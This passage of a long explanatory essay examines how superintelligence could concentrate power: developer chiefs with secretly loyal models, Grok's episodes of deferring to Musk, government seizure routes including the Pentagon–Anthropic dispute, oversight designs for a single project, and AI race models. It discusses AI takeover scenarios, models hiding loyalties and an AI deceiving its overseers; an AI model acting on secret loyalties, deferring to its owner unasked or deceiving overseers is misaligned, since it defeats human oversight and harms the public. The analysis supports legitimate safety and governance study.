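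Altman owns no direct stake in OpenAI, so he has no special votes to protect him. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26% of the company, appoints and removes the company's directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could keep this power even if it sold its stake. But Whitehead observes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that many of the same people sit on both boards, and that many of them joined after Altman returned from a brief dismissal. The foundation's directors would therefore often be judging themselves when they judged the company's directors.

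That dismissal, in November 2023, is the best evidence so far of how these arrangements work under strain. The board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board could legally dismiss him, but the employees had more real power because the company was worth little without them.

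Employees with that much leverage could also have forced out a chief executive who was planning something terrible, provided they knew about it. AI that replaced them would take away their leverage, whether they wanted to protect a leader or remove one. A threat to resign would mean very little if the company could run perfectly well without them.

A board could still legally replace the chief executive, but that would not change whom the AI obeys. OpenBrain's leader loses most of his formal authority in the autumn of 2027, when it no longer matters. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. To detect a secret loyalty, they would need technical help independent of the people and AI systems under suspicion.

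### Rules for the models themselves

Developers could try to build AI that refuses to help with a power grab, as people can. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation usurpers have always needed. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If training worked, a company head who replaced his staff with Claude would have millions of workers who would refuse to help him stage a coup.

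The rule covers only the models that Anthropic trains on it, and the constitution allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it. OpenBrain also has published rules, but its chief executive gets help from a version of Agent-3 that ignores them. A company could also publish one set of rules and use a different one internally. Kastner suggests requiring every sufficiently powerful model to follow the published rules, including models used only inside the company.

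Writing the rules is hard too. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim that the law is on their side, and an AI that always obeyed one of them could help that authority take over. Forethought warns against training AI to defer completely to a committee that interprets its rules, because then the committee could stage the coup. Forethought is unsure which rules would work best, and recommends testing models on an enormous range of strange cases before anyone relies on them.

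The chatbot Grok shows how easily an owner's views can get into a model. In February 2025, users found that its standing instructions included one to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a favourite subject of Musk's, in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's instructions.

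In July, a new version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, although its visible instructions didn't include this step. xAI said the model had identified the company as its maker and so looked up what the company or Musk thought. A model may therefore defer to its owner without being instructed to, because it has inferred who owns it.

These episodes fall far short of a secret loyalty. They were clumsy, users noticed each of them quickly, and a model that repeats its owner's opinions will not necessarily help him take power. They are better evidence about companies than about AI. If xAI's explanations are true, a single employee could change what Grok said to millions of people without anyone else checking, and a chief executive could probably have done so just as easily.

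### Rivals and governments

A company head who tried this would have competitors. Forethought notes that by April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each led at some point on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, so none had kept the lead. Competitors with equally good systems could check his models, sell the government a second opinion and fix software before he could attack it.

Public results can hide how far ahead one company is, because companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. During an intelligence explosion, those months could be a very long lead. A company could also plot to take power even if a competitor were equally good at AI research, because it might be the only one of the two with systems inside the defence ministry.

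Unlike companies, governments have armies. Police could arrest a chief executive today, and a power company could shut down his data centres. This is a very good reason to doubt that anyone could seize power with the AI of 2026. This reason will weaken if governments come to depend on his systems for intelligence, communications and weapons, since they would then be using his products to act against him. Governments can reduce the danger by buying critical systems from several independent developers and keeping some off-switches that don't rely on AI.

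Using one of these checks can weaken the other. A government that fears AI companies may want to merge them so it can supervise them. In Kastner's story, the merger eliminates the competitors most likely to expose the plot. A single national project would also tempt a head of state who wanted to use AI against the constitution.

### A human tyrant or an indifferent machine

Since progress on alignment could help a tyrant, it matters whether rule by a person would be better than rule by a misaligned AI.

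A human ruler may be preferable to an indifferent superintelligence because a person nearly always wants other people to exist. A tyrant may want admirers, company or children, while an indifferent superintelligence's goals include none of these. A tyrant could also satisfy any ordinary human desire with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and leave everyone else rich. Kastner's ruler does roughly that, and his subjects have peace, prosperity and new medicines, though he alone decides their future.

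Tom Davidson argued in January 2025 that a human takeover might nevertheless be worse than an AI takeover. Today's AI models are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people, and anyone who seizes the world is likely to be unusually ruthless. People can also enjoy domination and revenge. A paperclip-making AI would kill people for their atoms, but it would have no reason to keep them alive to hurt them.

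Davidson's comparison with today's models needs care, because an AI that took over would hardly be typical either. It would have had to ignore or deceive the people it was supposed to serve. If it resembled the single-minded paperclip maker, almost any human ruler would be better for human survival. But an AI that had absorbed a good deal of ordinary decency along with a few strange goals might rule more kindly than a vindictive man. The worst human rulers have committed genocide, and the AI Futures Project counts genocide among the possible results of a takeover like the one in its story.

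A human ruler could also change his mind and give away some of his power, because he grew bored or ashamed or took good advice from his own superintelligence. An AI that protected its goals from change, as Bostrom expected, would not do this. But the ruler could instead become worse, and people would not be free while he could take away their freedom whenever he liked.

### How long such rule could last

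The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed only about a tenth. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce could do without insiders. Forethought expects that he could replace even the allies who had helped him take power. Strikes would also be much less effective, because machines would be doing the work.

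Old age would be harder to deal with. He might live much longer with better medicine, or order his systems to keep carrying out his wishes after his death. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without error and pursue it for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Digital systems can keep many identical copies of their goals and repair any copy that has changed, which human institutions can't do with their founders' beliefs.

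This requires the systems to stay loyal through every upgrade. If each new generation has a 99.9% chance of remaining loyal, and the ruler introduces ten generations a year, the chance that loyalty lasts a century is about 37%. He could avoid this risk by no longer upgrading and regularly comparing his systems with the originals. That would be possible for a ruler with no rivals, the singleton that Bostrom feared, but Kastner's ruler has to keep upgrading because China still has a superintelligence of its own.

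## How a government could seize superintelligence

A company head who wanted to rule a country would have to gain control of its army, police and laws. A government already controls these and lacks only the AI. State seizure could therefore take much less scheming than the takeover in Kastner's story. It could also be legal, and many voters might welcome it. The danger depends on how much control the government gets and whether anyone could then stop its leader from misusing the system.

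### The atomic precedent

The United States has monopolised a dangerous technology before. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, belonged to the government, but companies and universities did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for the army, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The government paid for the whole project and decided who could know about it.

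After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved control from the army to a civilian commission. The President appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. The commission owned the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that bombs need) and the plants that made it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon. Information about making bombs was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. A spy who passed it on could face execution.

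Even this monopoly had gaps. Scientists were free to leave, and many went back to their universities when the war ended. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949. The government also never had to take the bomb from anyone, since it had funded the work from the start. Private investors paid for today's AI, and they would expect something in return if the government took it.

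### What each route would give the state

Outright nationalisation would give a government everything a developer owns, including its model weights, data centres and code. An American president probably can't order it alone. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he lacked the authority without Congress. Congress could pass a nationalisation law, but the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of Big Tech* (2026) puts the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion, more than half of annual federal spending.

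The staff could still resign, and a secret project would exclude some of them because foreign citizens rarely get security clearances. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Losing such people would badly damage a project today, but it would matter much less if AI did the research, because whoever seized the weights would then have most of the workforce too.

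A president who wanted to avoid Congress might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows him to make companies accept government orders ahead of other customers, and to control the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that, read literally, the act would let him reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. AI companies would lose their business even though their ownership hadn't changed. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

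Presidents of both parties have found new uses for the Defense Production Act. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) calls the law a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. The Biden administration used it to make AI developers report their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), though Trump revoked the underlying order a year later.

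The government can more easily use the Act to buy a product than to make a company change one. The Act's regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. A developer that sells only a model trained to refuse certain tasks could argue that a version without those refusals is a different product, and a court would have to decide.

Section 708 of the same Act could help a government combine rival developers. It protects competitors from antitrust law while they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the President initiates and the Attorney General approves. The second Trump administration has used it for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. A similar agreement for AI could let the leading companies pool their research without being nationalised.

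A government can also buy shares, or accept them as a gift. How much control it gains depends on the rights attached to them. When the US government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions. In the same year, it received a single "golden share" in US Steel that lets the President veto decisions such as closing certain plants. The golden share gives the government more power over the company than the Intel shares do, although the Intel shares are worth billions of dollars more.

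Contracts give a government influence over a developer for as long as the developer wants the government's business, but they don't oblige it to hand over everything it builds. In early 2026, during a question-and-answer session on X, someone asked Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would compel it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. According to a summary on the technology forum SoylentNews, she said no and explained: "We control which models we deploy". A government that depended on the company's systems might have to accept that answer.

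Secrecy rules would let officials decide who may know how the best systems work. American classification mainly covers information that the government owns or controls, so officials can't just declare a company's research secret. They can demand secrecy as a condition of a contract, use export controls to keep weights in the country, or ask Congress for an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. These measures would not make published methods secret again or give the government control of any system, but they would make it harder for outsiders to find out who controls one.

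A foreign state has no legal power over the developer, but it could steal the weights, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to prevent such a theft without their government's help. The foreign state would not get the developer's staff, chips or later improvements. But if the stolen model could do AI research, the state could use it to make its own improvements, at a pace that would depend largely on how many chips the state had.

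### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to mostly ignore AI until progress alarms them, and then to act very quickly, as they did when Covid spread in early 2020. He doesn't think they will need to literally nationalise the companies. The companies might become contractors, like the firms that build military aircraft, or agree more or less voluntarily to merge their efforts. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for enormous data centres.

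Aschenbrenner prefers this to private development for two main reasons. He doubts that a start-up can protect its weights from Chinese intelligence. He also thinks it would be reckless to let a company head command something more powerful than a nuclear arsenal, when the government has a chain of command and constitutional checks that have lasted for more than two centuries.

Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes two heads of AI companies who take the possibility seriously. Sam Altman said in early 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though it didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry that took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military would end up nationalised.

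It is too early to say whether Aschenbrenner's dates are right. He was right that the government would become much more involved. But in the government's first serious clash with a frontier developer, the Pentagon unexpectedly tried to remove the company from its supply chain instead of absorbing it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In September 2025 the Pentagon began to insist that it be allowed "all lawful uses" of the model. The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except those two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

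In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which Fortune called "a sort of soft nationalization". Instead, on 27 February, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The company's lawyers called this a contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

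Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite conclusions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
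| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | Enforcing contract terms in good faith isn't sabotage by an adversary | Training restrictions into Claude "manipulates" it, whatever the motive |

Lawfare reported that the government argued it distrusted Anthropic and feared undisclosed restrictions that could endanger soldiers and civilians. That worry is reasonable for any AI system used in war, because a model that unexpectedly refuses an order could get people killed. It's less clear why the Pentagon needed a blacklist to address it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply have stopped buying Claude, while the government's lawyer said it had to act quickly.

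The California judge also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The majority in Washington rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

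On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can continue to keep Claude out of its contractors' work.

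The Pentagon has not seized Anthropic, which still owns its weights and decides how to train its models. But the ruling could give the government much of what it would want from a seizure. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading covers every government contractor. If Anthropic is right, a developer that builds limits into its models risks losing both its government contracts and its sales to other contractors. The government could then get obedient systems from the remaining developers without taking over any of them.

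### From public stakes to a task force

Talk of public ownership grew in June, when the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary discussions with Altman and others at AI companies about the companies voluntarily giving shares to the government. Trump told reporters the next day that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was not taking part.

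*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) says that a 5% public stake in OpenAI, the figure most often linked with the company, has reportedly been discussed. A stake of that size would give the public some of the profits but very little control, since OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, to create a public fund with voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. A government that controlled the fund could have a decisive say in who runs the companies.

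Kalash argues that nationalisation begins with stakes, subsidies and government contracts, and that by this definition it has already begun. The definition is too broad to identify a seizure, because it would include a government that owned non-voting shares and had no influence over what a model did. He is right, though, that a series of modest steps could give a government control without an obvious moment of takeover.

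The government and the companies moved closer on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the companies remain in charge of their own systems.

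On the same day, Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. The Justice Department then created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October, which it made public on 5 November. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* explains, so these bodies are not waiting for a superintelligence to arrive.)

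The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends which to prioritize, and drafts guidance on when to prosecute. It also advises on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Two senior officials lead it and report to the Attorney General. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they begin an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency, and ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* adds that the process isn't meant to delay cases.

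None of this gives the government command of a model, but advance notice of every important case would help an administration that wanted to reward cooperative developers and punish others. There is no evidence so far that anyone has abused the task force this way. Congress may also examine the task force more closely. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies' dealings with the administration.

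Others want the government to go much further. On 30 October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

### China's hold over its developers

The Chinese state can pressure a developer without first establishing its legal power to do so. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The Communist Party has committees inside large private companies. It also leads the courts, so a company has little hope of stopping a determined official with a lawsuit. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. Developers must also register their public chatbots and submit them to security assessments.

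China's government has shown that it will discipline even the richest founders. In November 2020, shortly after Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, they halted the stock market listing of his company Ant Group, and he largely disappeared from public view for months. The government can also stop staff from leaving more easily than America's can. The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees of the AI developer DeepSeek had to hand in their passports.

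Despite this power, private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have had considerable freedom in their research, and such companies have produced China's best models. Heavy interference could drive away the people who make them. Regulators seem to understand this. Their 2023 rules for generative AI were softer than the draft and exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. Many Chinese developers also publish their weights, so the state can't have exclusive control of those models. American export restrictions limit the chips it can seize.

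State seizure would be harder to recognise in China than in America. The government might pass no new law and leave ownership unchanged, and only instruct the developer to stop publishing the weights and give certain officials the best version. Outsiders might learn of it months later, or infer it when new models suddenly stop appearing.

### What could follow a seizure

A lawful public project might resemble the Atomic Energy Commission. The legislature would vote on its budget, courts could hear complaints about it, and a new government would take it over after an election. Its leaders could make terrible mistakes, but the country would have a regular way to replace them.

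A leader could instead use the project to escape these limits. He would start with some advantages over Kastner's chief executive, since people are used to obeying him and he has legal authority to keep secrets. He can keep them even from very senior officials. Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him President.

The leader might begin by restricting the best version of the system to a small office that reported to him, citing the danger of espionage. The office could search tax records for offences by his opponents, read intercepted messages, and draft emergency decrees that a court would find hard to overturn. Much of this would look like ordinary administration. He could later give AI systems the work of soldiers and police, so he would no longer need people willing to use force for him. Judges could still rule against him and voters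 could still reject him, but nobody could make him leave.

South Korea's experience in 2024 shows the resistance such a leader could face. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 of its 300 members got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and a general later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the lawmakers out. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Loyal autonomous weapons might have cleared the building before the vote. But no army in 2026 could replace its soldiers with machines to that extent, so a leader who seized a superintelligence would probably still need human support for some time.

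The two uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, would be especially valuable to such a leader. This isn't evidence that the Pentagon wanted them for that purpose, and the Pentagon says it asked only for lawful uses. But the law is a weak limit if the leader's own lawyers decide what is lawful and courts take months to correct them. Anthropic went to the appeals court on 9 March and got its ruling 200 days later. If AI software were doubling in quality every half-month, as in the fastest examples of an intelligence explosion, it would double 13 times in that time.

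A Chinese leader faces fewer legal limits, since China has no competitive national elections and its legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2018. But he still depends on the Party and the army. In October 2025 the Party accused nine senior officers of corruption and expelled them, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. Repeated purges suggest that Xi Jinping can't be sure of his generals' loyalty. A superintelligence that obeyed him personally could free him from colleagues who might otherwise remove him.

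### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the American government should centralise AGI development. She asks how to make such a project safer, and recommends seven features:

- rules for reporting dangerous abilities and protecting dissenters
- procedures for pausing the work
- a civilian board with binding authority
- internal auditors and a separate team to estimate risk
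- a division to follow foreign progress and plan for crises
- a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- limits on automated research

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

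Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once by contacting a designated colleague. They would have to justify the halt to the auditors and risk team within about an hour, and if the threat seemed credible, the board would decide whether to continue. The President could also order a halt. Work would stop at fixed points as well, such as before training begins or before the project uses a new model internally. To continue, the team would have to present evidence that the system was safe and win a supermajority vote of the board.

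Congress would give the board its powers by law. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the President on atomic energy and was itself only advised by a panel of four physicists. She prefers the example of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members must be experts, though it too can only make recommendations. That board has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. If the AGI board followed the same rule and a supermajority meant four votes, the President's party could not approve a new AI model alone.

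A president might get around this by replacing the members. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for the board. Congress could pass protections against dismissal, but they would help only if the courts upheld them.

She also wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the research. If AI made the research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. The limit would be difficult to keep if officials believed China was close behind. She therefore wants the division that estimates Chinese progress to be independent of the teams building AGI, which would have a motive to exaggerate that progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own project less cautious.

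The plan does much more to prevent accidents than to restrain a leader. Hastings-Woodhouse puts the concentration of power outside her scope, except to recommend preparations for an "internal coup" by people within the project, which might include shutting the systems down or calling in the military. But if the President led the coup, he would command the military. The board would be little help, since it would judge only technical safety and leave strategic uses to others. It could approve a system that faithfully spied on the opposition.

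A project designed to guard against this danger would also have to control who gives the system orders. It could, for instance, log every instruction in a record that no official could erase, and let legislators from both parties inspect it. Forethought's proposal to share access to dangerous abilities among groups that watch one another would apply to a president as well as a chief executive, with the same risk of leaks.

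### Whether the public should have control

The democratic case for public control is that nobody elected the people who run AI companies. Ackerman objects to giving them power over people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives, and Sanders wants the public to help decide the technology's future. Aschenbrenner cares more about security and the chain of command. All three would end private control of superintelligence, so a founder could not use it to overthrow the government.

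Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute thinks this is an old mistake. He writes in the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for far-reaching political control. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick mocks people who used to call Democrats socialists and now support federal ownership. Kalash accepts a small public stake but fears that politicians would use it to shape what models say or to protect favoured companies. He would put the shares in a separate fund with limited or no voting rights, and forbid any exemption from antitrust or safety law.

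Kalash's fund would be a good way to share profits, but it deliberately leaves the companies in control, so it would not satisfy anyone worried about private rule. Giving the government enough power to overrule a founder also gives that power to whoever leads the government. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that centralising development would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. There would also be no second American developer with a different model and a different view of the evidence if the single project's managers missed a sign of misalignment or a spy got past its guards.

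Security is the best argument for government involvement, since companies may be unable to keep out a determined foreign state by themselves. It is a weaker argument for government ownership, because intelligence agencies could help several companies screen their staff and defend their data centres while those companies continued to compete. This would cost more than guarding one site and leave more places to attack, but it would not put the country's only superintelligence under one person's command.

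## How competition changes what developers risk

One person is less likely to end up in command of a superintelligence when several developers compete than when there is a single project, but competition also gives developers a reason to hurry. A company that spends three months checking a model may fall behind one that spends three weeks. Competition can therefore make a disaster more likely even when every developer would prefer to be careful.

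### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

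A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, its enmity, is how much it minds the rival winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### What a lead buys

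Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower therefore stays behind if:

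s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

If the leader's safety is above Δ/e, the follower overtakes it by cutting its own safety. The leader then has to cut safety to get back in front, and the follower cuts again, until the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/e. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader ends up with the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, as in the 2013 paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the enmity is only 0.2, the leader's safety rises to 1 and there is no disaster, even though neither team has become better at building AI.

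In the dangerous case, both teams would gain by agreeing on total safety, which would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could then win by breaking the agreement and cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff to almost 0.8. If the enmity were 0.2 instead, the follower would have no reason to cheat, because the leader's safe victory would already be worth 0.8 to it. The agreement is therefore stable if the lead is at least as large as the enmity, but otherwise someone has to enforce it.

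### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ (mu). A small μ means that the teams differ little in skill, so cutting corners can easily decide the race. If μ and the enmity are both 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
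| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

These percentages are illustrations, since nobody knows the true values of μ or e. Extra teams usually increase the danger because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But extra teams can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 4, the risk is slightly lower with five teams (4.0%) than with two (4.7%).

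Surprisingly, development is safest when teams don't know where they stand in the race. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and it might spoil a victory it would have had anyway. It has a much clearer reason to take the risk if it knows a rival is just behind.

But in a later model, presented in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that information can also reduce the danger if the teams discover that they are far apart. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. An intelligence explosion that turns a three-month lead into a 64-fold advantage would create that kind of race.

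Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores another method, in which developers promise to donate much of any enormous profits, so that losing the race is less bad. Developers might sign because, in the race model, the two teams in the table have an average payoff of 0.25 when everyone's capability is public, and would have three times that if both took full precautions.

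### Whether real developers would behave this way

Racing could reduce safety even if no company deliberately cut its precautions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems are no more capable than it knows how to handle. If competition halves the time between capability levels, safety researchers have half as long to study systems at each level. Automated safety research could make up for some of this, but only if it sped up as much as the rest of the work.

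In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. A country that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway can't avoid the consequences by holding back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Whether countries race depends largely on whether one country's restraint changes what the other does.

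*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records two sceptical objections to the idea of a race. The first is that capabilities will just continue to improve, with no point at which anybody has won. The second is that nobody would race without any thought to safety. The second doesn't apply to the race model, in which teams usually take some precautions but not enough. The first is stronger, because the pressure in the model depends on the belief that a lead could become permanent. A company that would lose only some customers by being a few months late has much less reason to gamble.

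### The Manhattan trap

That belief is also the main argument for an American crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) examine what follows if two assumptions behind this argument are true: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival.

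A rival state that shared these beliefs would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Even if nobody attacked, the winner might lose control of its system. To beat every army and every other AI, the system would have to improve too quickly for anyone else to keep up, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Such a system could also defeat its owner's army. If it did obey, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could use it to end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

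Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because foreign spies could still steal the research and help the rivals the project was supposed to beat, while rivals who couldn't steal it would have more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

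The 2 is the weakest number in the example. A government confident that it could win, control the system and remain a democracy might put its lone victory at 12, and it would then race regardless of what its rival did. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who take all three dangers seriously, but many supporters of racing think a careful government could avoid them.

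### The trouble with stopping alone

Supporters of racing reply that a country that stops alone lets others take the lead. Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs support this, since a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, but would get 1 by racing too.

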